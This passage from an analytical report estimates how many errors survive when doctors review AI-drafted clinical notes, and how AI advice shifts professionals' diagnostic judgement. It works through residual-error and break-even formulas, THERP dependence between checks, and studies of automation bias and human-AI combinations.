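**Omissions.** The doctors who checked the patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although O'Kane and colleagues conclude that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Doctors in Zhou and colleagues' study reduced the number of missing words by 24% and the number of added words by 18%, but missing words are probably easier to notice than a missing allergy because they usually leave a damaged sentence.

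How a clinic words the reviewer's task probably affects which errors the reviewer catches. In one prompt, Fox and colleagues mainly asked an AI judge whether anything the note worded differently from the transcript would mislead a clinician, and told it to pass the note if nothing would. A judge that follows this literally never considers an allergy that the note leaves out. A clinic that tells its doctors to "check that everything in the note is correct" also isn't asking them to look for omissions. Nobody seems to have tested whether the fact-by-fact check that helped AI judges also helps doctors review scribe notes.

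### Adding another reviewer

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which transcriptionists removed about nine in ten clinically significant errors. Checking the text was their whole job, and they had the recording. But they were correcting drafts full of obvious mistakes, and might do much worse with an AI scribe's polished text. A clinic would also have to pay them, which would use up some of the money and time the scribe saves.

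Software can serve as a faster second reviewer. In the test by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the planted errors and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25.1 seconds. In the Chinese study, the language model DeepSeek-R1 detected 83% of errors, about the same as the radiologists. But it had a serious weakness for a tool meant to catch fabrications, because it found only 53% of the errors in which something had been added to the report, compared with 89% for the best radiologist.

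*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* reported a much worse result. The researchers made four copies of each of 256 reports and put one error in each copy, such as a wrong body part, an impossible finding or an inappropriate recommendation. Detecting these errors takes more medical knowledge than detecting a spelling mistake, which may partly explain the difference from the GPT-4 result. All 1,024 reports in the detection test contained an error, so a program that flagged every report would have had a perfect hit rate. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a clinic should test any AI checker on its own mix of planted errors and clean notes before relying on it.

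## Calculating the error rate of the whole chain

If a clinic knows how often its drafts are wrong and how many of the wrong ones its doctors correct, it can work out how many wrong notes reach the record. It can then compare that number with the number under its old way of working.

### The residual error rate

Let d be the draft error rate and c the detection rate. The residual error rate, the share of notes still wrong after review, is

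r = d × (1 − c)

If 31 of 100 drafts are wrong and the doctors correct a third of those, about 21 wrong notes remain (31 × 2/3). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same calculation to any work that an AI drafts and a person then checks.

Reviewers also introduce errors, for instance when a doctor deletes a true statement she has forgotten. If i is the share of correct drafts that reviewers make wrong, then

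r = d × (1 − c) + (1 − d) × i

With i at 2%, the 69 correct drafts produce another 1.4 wrong notes, for a total of about 22.

Both rates must be measured per draft and cover the same kinds of error. A doctor who has an independent 80% chance of catching each error will fully correct a draft with three errors only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A clinic that used 80% as its detection rate for such drafts would greatly underestimate the number of wrong notes.

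The formula also assumes that somebody reviews every draft. If software selects some drafts for review and releases the others, the clinic needs the error rate among the released ones. *Auditing the Judge* derives it for AI answers in general. If b is the share of drafts selected and g is the share of all wrong drafts that are among them, the error rate among the released drafts is

d × (1 − g) / (1 − b)

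Suppose the software selects 40% of the drafts, including 70% of the wrong ones. If d is 31%, 15.5% of the released notes are wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) warns against comparing such gains across populations with different error rates, because d multiplies the result. A clinic choosing between two selection tools should therefore test both on the same drafts.

### The break-even detection rate

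Doctors who write their own notes make mistakes too, and correct some of them before signing. If h is the share of human-written notes that are wrong at first and s is the share of those that self-checking corrects, the baseline chain leaves h × (1 − s) wrong. Leaving aside the errors reviewers introduce, the chain with AI does at least as well if

c ≥ 1 − h × (1 − s) / d

Suppose 20 of 100 human-written notes are wrong and the writers correct a quarter of them when checking their own work, so 15 remain wrong. If 31 of 100 AI drafts are wrong, reviewers must catch at least 52% of them (1 − 15/31) to match that result. If they catch only a third, about 21 notes will still be wrong, six more than without AI.

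These inputs are illustrative. The 20 and the 31 come from Palm and colleagues' comparison of hallucinations, and the quarter is invented. A third is close to the result of a simulation with AI-drafted messages to patients, in which 13 to 15 of 20 doctors did not adequately deal with the errors, according to epocrates and PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

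If reviewers also spoil 2% of the correct drafts, the break-even rate rises to 56%. But if only 15 of 100 drafts were wrong, the AI chain would match the baseline even without review.

The break-even rate depends on the ratio of h to d, so it stays the same if a different standard for counting errors changes both rates by the same factor. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the review standard. If a different standard doubled the error rates here from 20% and 31% to 40% and 62%, reviewers would still have to catch 52%. A clinic can check whether both rates change by the same factor by applying two standards to both sets of notes.

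### Adding the pharmacist

In the penicillin example, the pharmacist could still stop the prescription after Dr Ahmed has signed a note that omits the allergy. How much this check helps depends on what the pharmacist can see.

Suppose 1,000 patients mention a penicillin allergy on the phone. The scribe omits it from 30 notes, the doctors restore it in 10, and the other 20 patients are later prescribed a penicillin. A pharmacist who sees only the note and the prescription won't catch any of these 20 errors, however carefully she reads, because neither document mentions the allergy.

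Suppose she has a separate record that lists the allergy for 14 of the 20 patients, and she notices a listed allergy 90% of the time. She will stop about 13 prescriptions, and about 7 patients will get the penicillin. Even if she noticed every listed allergy, the 6 patients whose allergies aren't listed would still get it. In general, if v is the share of errors that her source can reveal and e is the share of those that she catches, the share of all errors she misses is 1 − v × e. She needs a better source to raise v, because training can raise only e.

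*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks on US food-assistance payments, includes the same limit. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors. When it flagged all of them, 21 did, but it still missed the kinds of error it could not detect. Ordinary review of the unflagged cases could find some of those, and adding that review raised the counts to 25 and 27.

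### When two checks fail together

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and fail independently, together they miss only 1%. The assumption of independence, which is often wrong, makes a second check look very effective.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose a fifth of all errors are omissions, and each of two doctors misses half of the omissions but catches every other error. Each doctor then misses 10% of all errors. If they miss omissions independently of each other, both miss a quarter of the omissions, or 5% of all errors. That is five times the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

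THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is a method from nuclear safety that adjusts for this dependence between checks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations are versions of one formula. If k is the probability that the second check misses an error when it works alone, and a is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, the probability that it misses an error the first check has already missed is

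a + (1 − a) × k

The table uses k = 10% and a first check that also misses 10%.

| Dependence | a | THERP equation | Second check misses after a first miss | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.29% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The second check therefore removes less than half of the errors the first one missed when dependence is high, and none of them when dependence is complete.

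Analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. In newer guidance, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, tells them to ask first whether the two failures are independent or completely dependent, and to analyse the levels in between only if they are neither. The case of the pharmacist who sees only the note doesn't need that further analysis, because her check depends completely on Dr Ahmed's for the omitted allergy.

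Dependence increases the miss rate most for good checks. If an AI checker misses 75% of omissions when it works alone, high dependence on the doctor's review would raise that to about 88%. The same dependence would raise the miss rate of a better check from 10% to 55%. A clinic with an excellent second reviewer therefore has more reason to keep the two reviews separate, for instance by giving the second reviewer the recording but not the first reviewer's conclusions.

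The THERP weights look more scientific than they are. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park's data come from students who raised the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures. The list includes only pairs that failed together at least once, so it may exaggerate dependence. The researchers also took the basic error probability from another method instead of measuring it. In their preliminary regression, dependence was weaker when the two actions used different areas of the screen. This fits the idea that checks should use different sources, but it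 is very weak evidence about doctors and pharmacists.

A clinic can estimate a for its own reviewers by having two of them check the same planted errors separately. If the first misses w errors, and the second misses m of those w, then

a = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

Suppose the second reviewer misses 10% of all the planted errors, but 8 of the 20 (40%) that the first reviewer missed. Then a = (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.33, which is between moderate and high dependence. With only 20 errors in the calculation, the true value could be much lower or higher.

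### Weighting errors by harm

The calculations so far treat a misspelt street name and a missing allergy as equally bad. The clinic can avoid this by calculating a residual error rate for each level of harm, multiplying each rate by that level's weight, and adding the results. In this invented example, each note counts once, under its worst error.

| Per 1,000 notes | Baseline, signed notes | AI drafts | AI chain, signed notes |
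|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | 140 | 300 | 90 |
| Serious error | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| All wrong notes | 150 | 340 | 110 |
| Weighted harm (minor 0.05, serious 1) | 17 | 55 | 24.5 |

The AI chain reduces the number of wrong notes by more than a quarter but doubles the number of serious errors. The doctors catch 70% of the minor errors but only 50% of the serious ones, which could happen if many of the serious errors are omissions. The AI chain would do less harm overall only if five minor errors did more harm than one serious error (a weight above 0.2 for each minor error).

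When comparing results, the number of serious errors matters more than their share of all errors. In the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, the number of errors involving clinical information fell from 1,288 to 124 after transcriptionists edited the text. Those errors still rose from 15.8% to 26.9% of all errors, because the transcriptionists removed an even larger proportion of the other errors.

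The grading also adds uncertainty. A doctor graded 20 missing facts for Fox and colleagues without seeing the existing grades. The doctor's grades matched the existing ones 70% of the time and never differed by more than one grade. A clinic could have two people grade its errors and check whether the verdict depends on who does the grading.

If the AI saves time but leaves more errors, Lijo suggests calculating a break-even time per error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and leaves three extra errors per 100 tasks saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 18/0.03, or 600, minutes to deal with. In the earlier example, the AI chain left 5.7 more wrong notes per 100. If it saved three minutes per note, the limit would be about 53 minutes per error. This calculation makes sense for errors that mainly lead to a few extra phone calls, but the harm from a severe allergic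 reaction can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

### Which input decides the verdict

The next table uses unweighted errors again and varies one input at a time. The other inputs stay at their values from the break-even example, with a detection rate of one third. The last two columns show how many more wrong notes per 100 the AI chain leaves than the baseline. A negative number means it leaves fewer.

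| Input | Value in the example | Range tested | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of reviewers | 33% | 25% to 90% | +8.3 | −11.9 |
| Error rate of human-written notes | 20% | 10% to 30% | +13.2 | −1.8 |
| Error rate of AI drafts | 31% | 20% to 40% | −1.7 | +11.7 |
| Share of errors corrected by self-checking | 25% | 0% to 50% | +0.7 | +10.7 |
| Correct drafts that reviewers spoil | 0% | 0% to 5% | +5.7 | +9.1 |

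The detection rate matters most here, partly because its range is so wide. Tests of reviewers on different material have given very different results. A clinic that has measured its own detection rate well might find that the main uncertainty is now the error rate of its human-written notes.

Varying one input at a time can also miss combinations that reverse the verdict. Neither a draft error rate of 25% nor a detection rate of 45% would reverse it alone, but together they leave 13.75 wrong notes per 100, fewer than the baseline's 15.

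*READY or Not* (2026), which studies when companies can rely on AI agents, similarly finds that review is important. It recalculated its results with different assumed success rates for human review, keeping the evidence about the agents the same. Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% increased the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, no policy that still used the agents could achieve a reliability above 0.775.

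Some models leave this input out. To study other parts of the system, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that human reviewers are always right. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a clinic that made the same assumption would set c to 100% and conclude that its reviewed notes contain no errors, however many the drafts had.

### Invented precision and changing behaviour

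One objection to such models is that their precise-looking numbers rest on guesses. Often the clinic doesn't know its draft error rate exactly, because the people who judge the drafts make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if nobody knows how reliable the human judges are, one judgement per output is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy. Determining it takes further assumptions, repeated judgements or a procedure for resolving disagreements.

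The model d × (1 − c) also leaves out a lot, such as the effect of a doctor who stops reporting errors because the practice manager dislikes complaints. French and colleagues (2009) argue in *Human Reliability Analysis* that no method had yet incorporated everything known about individual, team and organisational behaviour into an overall estimate of risk.

Nuclear analysts have rules for limiting false precision. An NRC guide to the THERP handbook shows several decimal places "merely to illustrate the arithmetic" and tells analysts to round their final answers. They also have to record the source of each number. If they doubt that an error is likely enough to matter, they should include it and test how much it changes the result.

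The break-even rate is also easier to defend than a prediction, because the clinic can test its reviewers against it. Suppose they correct 60 of 100 planted errors. That is above the required 52%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so the clinic needs a larger test before it can conclude that the AI chain is at least as good.

The more serious objection is that people change how they work when they start using the tool. Having separate symbols for d and c in the formula can lead people to improve one and assume that the other stays the same.

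In Lijo's model, a person who spends V minutes checking finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors and ten minutes catches 86%. The person weighs the time spent checking against the consequences of missing an error.

If she knows how often the AI is wrong, she checks just enough to keep the residual error rate at

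κ / (C − R)

where C is the cost of a missed error and R the cost of repairing one she finds, both in minutes. With C at 600 and R at 10, this is about 0.85%, whether the AI is wrong in 5% of drafts or 30%. A better AI saves her time but leaves just as many errors, until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and she stops checking altogether.

If she believes the AI is ten times as accurate as it is, she does worse. As long as the true error rate is above 8.5%, she saves about 12 minutes per task but lets through ten times as many errors. After counting the time lost to those errors, she loses 33.5 minutes per task.

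The exact figures depend on the assumed detection curve. With other curves, the residual error rate no longer stays constant as the AI improves, although overtrust still never leads to fewer errors. Lijo tested the prediction about overtrust only on AI reviewers, so doctors may behave differently. The reviewers checked briefs containing nine numbers from company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer numbers and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

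If behaviour changes, the formula works only with a detection rate measured on the tool in use. The clinic can calculate how far detection could fall before an upgrade left more wrong notes than the old version. If the upgrade reduced the draft error rate from 31% to 20%, doctors who caught 60% of the old version's errors would have to catch at least 38% of the new version's.

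## How AI advice changes professional judgement

Dr Ahmed can check a draft note against the recording of the visit, but when the software suggests a diagnosis, she usually has nothing comparable to check it against. She has to judge it by her own view of the case, and reading the suggestion may already have changed that view.

AI advice can correct a professional's mistake or lead her to abandon a right answer. To judge whether the advice helps, an evaluator needs to know what the professional would have decided without it.

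### Over-reliance and under-reliance

For a question with one right answer, there are four possible cases:

| | She would be right alone | She would be wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | The advice agrees with her | She gains if she switches. If she keeps her own answer, she under-relies |
| **The AI is wrong** | She loses if she switches, because she over-relies | She stays wrong, unless the advice makes her think again |

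Over-reliance means giving up a right judgement for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong judgement when the advice is right. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor can also over-rely on advice she has examined carefully and found convincing. If she accepts wrong advice when she would have been wrong anyway, her decision is still bad, but she hasn't given up a right judgement. A study that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance will therefore overstate the harm.

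Researchers can measure either by asking for the doctor's answer before they show her the advice. Answering first may make her stick to her answer more than she would in a clinic where the advice appears first.

### Calculating the net effect

Suppose an AI is right in 85% of cases. Professionals working alone would get 20% of those cases wrong, and the AI's advice persuades them to switch to the right answer in 60% of the cases they would have got wrong. The gain from correct advice is 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.102, or 10.2 percentage points.

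In the other 15% of cases, the AI is wrong. Professionals would get 70% of these cases right alone, but the advice misleads them in 40% of the cases they would have got right. This lowers accuracy by 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. Overall accuracy still rises by 6 points, from 78.5% to 84.5%.

If the AI is right in only 65% of cases and the other figures stay the same, the gain falls to 7.8 points and the loss rises to 9.8. The advice now makes decisions worse by 2 points. In general,

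net effect = q × w × p − (1 − q) × v × m

where q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, w is the share of those that professionals would get wrong alone, and p is how often the advice then persuades them. When the AI is wrong, v is the share of cases that professionals would get right alone, and m is how often the advice then misleads them.

With these figures, AI advice makes the professionals more accurate if the AI is right in more than 70% of cases. An AI doesn't have to be more accurate than the professionals to help them. For example, if it is right in 75% of cases, the professionals would be right in 77.5% of cases on their own and 79.5% with its advice.

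It might seem that professionals should simply trust a good AI more. But trust tends to increase both p and m, so the effect depends on the AI:

| How professionals respond | Net effect if the AI is right in 85% of cases | Net effect if it is right in 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded 60%, misled 40% | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| More trusting: persuaded 80%, misled 60% | +7.3 | −4.3 |
| Always follow the AI | +6.5 | −11.5 |
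| Better at telling good advice from bad: persuaded 80%, misled 40% | +9.4 | +0.6 |

Weighting errors by the harm they do can change the conclusion here too. In the first example, the benefit would disappear if the average new error did more than 2.4 times (10.2/4.2) as much harm as the average error avoided.

### Reliance in 736 dermatology decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures for this calculation. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, first alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages to support its answer. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

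Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64.3%), which raised accuracy by 14.9 points. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35.4%), which lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. They also gave up a right answer in six decisions where CORA agreed with it, perhaps through second thoughts or a slip, so the net gain was 11.8 points.

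The loss was small partly because the physicians and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong. The counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and that in 44 of those the physician was already wrong, so the advice could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Overlapping errors make a second check less useful, but they also limit the harm bad advice can do.

CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. Always copying it wouldn't be safe in a clinic, where CORA may do worse. The study used only the questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, less than half of the original set. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

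The citations seemed to make CORA more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one cited passage supported it, compared with 34.0% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they didn't. A passage about the right disease may look like support even if it doesn't establish the answer.

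These last numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more willing to rate a passage as supporting it. Still, a link to a source doesn't guarantee that readers will use it to catch mistakes.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings with AI. Diagnoses improved more often than they worsened.

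### Correct and falsified advice for trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that deliberately gave some doctors bad advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual resources. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted the recommendations, both in the group given bad advice and in the other group.

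The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged and another 22 to receive recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed.

The group with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with partly falsified advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with partly falsified advice.

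The effect on the falsified cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the averages include three cases with unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the three falsified cases was about 23 points, rather than 11.6. This assumes that the errors didn't also make physicians distrust the correct recommendations.

The trial's most important limitation is that no group worked without AI. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap could also have arisen because correct advice improved scores. If the physicians would have scored 73% on their own, the correct advice raised their score by about 12 points and the partly falsified advice left it roughly unchanged. If they would have scored 85%, the correct advice had no effect and the partly falsified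 advice lowered their score by about 12 points. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations or a combination of them.

For the same reason, it can't show how much of the gap was due to over-reliance. A physician who had no diagnosis of her own and accepted a false one did badly, but she didn't give up a right answer. The gap also isn't an estimate of the net effect in a clinic, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong.

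The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered a lot, even though the physicians had trained in evaluating AI output and didn't have to use it. There was no untrained group, so we don't know whether the training reduced the effect.

In 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested whether warning cues help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families.

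The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but both groups had AI, so the trial shows that the cues helped physicians who were using it. It doesn't show whether AI with cues is better than no AI. The cue group saw both kinds of cue, so it isn't clear which one worked. The difference is also an average over all six cases, which could hide harm in some of them. For example, a cue that made physicians suspicious of everything could help with the false recommendations but hurt with the correct ones.

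The traffic light may not have made physicians check more carefully either. It gave them ratings from three more AI systems, and a physician who obeys a red light may be relying on AI as much as before. It would be useful to know what physicians do when the light is green and the recommendation is wrong. This could happen often in practice if the rating models share ChatGPT's weaknesses, and tests that use errors inserted by researchers may not reveal whether they do.

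### Joint Activity Testing

A falsified recommendation is an extreme case. Morey, Rayo and Woods developed Joint Activity Testing to measure how people perform as the AI's advice ranges from very good to very bad. The evaluator chooses cases on which the AI does well, moderately well or badly, has people work on them with and without the AI, and reports the results for each kind of case separately instead of averaging them.

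AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) gives the developers' account of a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both.

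Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are the change in participants' concern divided by the gap between their concern for emergencies and for other patients without AI. For example, if a nurse without AI would rate their concern at 8 for an emergency and 4 for a stable patient, a misleading prediction that made them 100% worse would lower their concern for the emergency by 4 points, to the same level as for the stable patient.

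The loss was about 1.8 times the gain, but the net effect depends on how often each occurs. If every prediction were as good or as misleading as these extremes, about 64% would have to be good for the gains to offset the losses. Real predictions also fall in between, so a hospital would need to know how often its own tool's predictions are good, misleading or somewhere in between.

The AI did badly on some cases that the nurses found easy on their own. This gave it more chances to turn a correct judgement into a wrong one, although in principle the nurses and the AI could have corrected each other's mistakes. In the formula, v was high, whereas in the dermatology study the physicians and CORA were often wrong on the same cases.

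Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The developers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that laziness wasn't the explanation. Almost all the participants were students, though, so the test provides little evidence about nurses with years of experience in intensive care. The developers are building software for this kind of test, so they have an interest in its adoption.

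### Experience, effort and the form of the advice

The developers of Joint Activity Testing say that experience doesn't reliably predict who can recover from an AI's mistakes. A mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that experience helped but was far from enough. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

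Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. As in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, these figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so the 60-point drop for inexperienced readers doesn't show how much worse they did with wrong advice than they would have done without AI.

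In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment, pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A clinic could reduce this effort by making suggestions as quick to reject as to accept.

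The format of an AI's explanation can matter as much as whether it gives one. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists did best when the language model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Why an accurate AI did not help radiologists

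Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. For each medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists assessed the same patient in all four ways, at least two weeks apart.

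Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the participants' and the AI's estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When participants could see the AI's predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

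On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident, and usually right, that a condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist updates her estimate:

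log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(L) + d × log(odds before)

A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. L is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. An ideal reader would have b = d = 1, and would calculate L only among X-rays that look like this one to her, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

In the model that fitted the data best, radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's information too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen themselves, which is a form of correlation neglect.

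An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray, estimates a 20% chance of disease, and would order a follow-up if the chance were above 30%. The AI flags the X-ray. Overall, flags are four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. But among X-rays with a shadow like this one, they are only 1.5 times as common, because the AI is reacting to the shadow too.

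| How she uses the flag | New odds | New probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% | No |
| Gives it too little weight (b = 0.5) | 0.25 × √1.5 ≈ 0.31 | 23% | No |
| Treats it as independent | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Makes both mistakes | 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 | 33% | Yes |

Giving the AI too little weight never, by itself, makes her decision worse than having no AI. Her estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any change she makes to her decision is correct. Her decisions get worse when she treats the flag as independent evidence. In the last row, she does this and orders a follow-up she shouldn't, even though she discounts the AI heavily.

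If a hospital noticed that its radiologists were giving the AI too little weight, encouraging them to trust it more could make their estimates worse. If they still treated the AI as independent, the radiologist in the example would go from 33% to 50%, even further from the correct 27%. She needs to learn what the AI's prediction adds to what she can already see, which is much harder to teach than trusting the AI more.

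Agarwal and colleagues also used their data to calculate who should assess each patient. For most patients the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely both together. Many more patients would benefit from having both if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information. These results come from a calculation, not a trial of such a system, and apply to an AI published in 2019 that uses only the X-ray.

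A hospital that isn't willing to let an AI read X-rays alone could try a simpler approach, such as showing radiologists the AI's predictions only when its confidence is high. The radiologists might learn that a missing prediction means the AI's confidence was low, so the hospital would have to test this approach with its own radiologists too.

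## Comparing decisions made with and without AI

Before a hospital tests AI assistance, it has to choose what to compare it with, because the same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison.

### Which comparison answers which question

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. They scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An evaluator can make three comparisons with figures like these:

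- Physicians with GPT-4 against physicians alone. This shows whether the assistance helps, and here it made little difference.
- Physicians with GPT-4 against GPT-4 alone. This shows whether the person adds anything. The physicians scored 16 points lower than the model they were using.
- Physicians with GPT-4 against the better of the two. This shows whether combining them beats simply picking one. GPT-4 alone did better than physicians alone, so the gap is again 16 points.

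A clinic considering an AI tool mainly needs to know whether its staff make better decisions with the tool than without it. The comparison has to be with the baseline chain, which is how the clinic makes those decisions now. If two radiologists read every scan today, an AI chain that beats one radiologist may still be less reliable than the two together.

The comparison with AI alone matters if the clinic could realistically let the AI decide, or if it wants to know whether its reviewers improve the AI's output. The 92% doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor, because someone had already chosen the facts for the written cases. With a scribe, the clinic can easily make this comparison by saving each draft before the doctor edits it.

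The strictest comparison is between the professional and AI working together and whichever of them does better alone. It is slightly unfair to the combination because researchers usually use the same data to determine which one is better. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right in 80% of cases, but in a small study one scores 78% and the other 82% by chance. A combination that is also right in 80% of cases will seem two points worse than the better one.

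### What the meta-analyses found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone, with a pooled g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

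The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues. When classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's advice therefore improved people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

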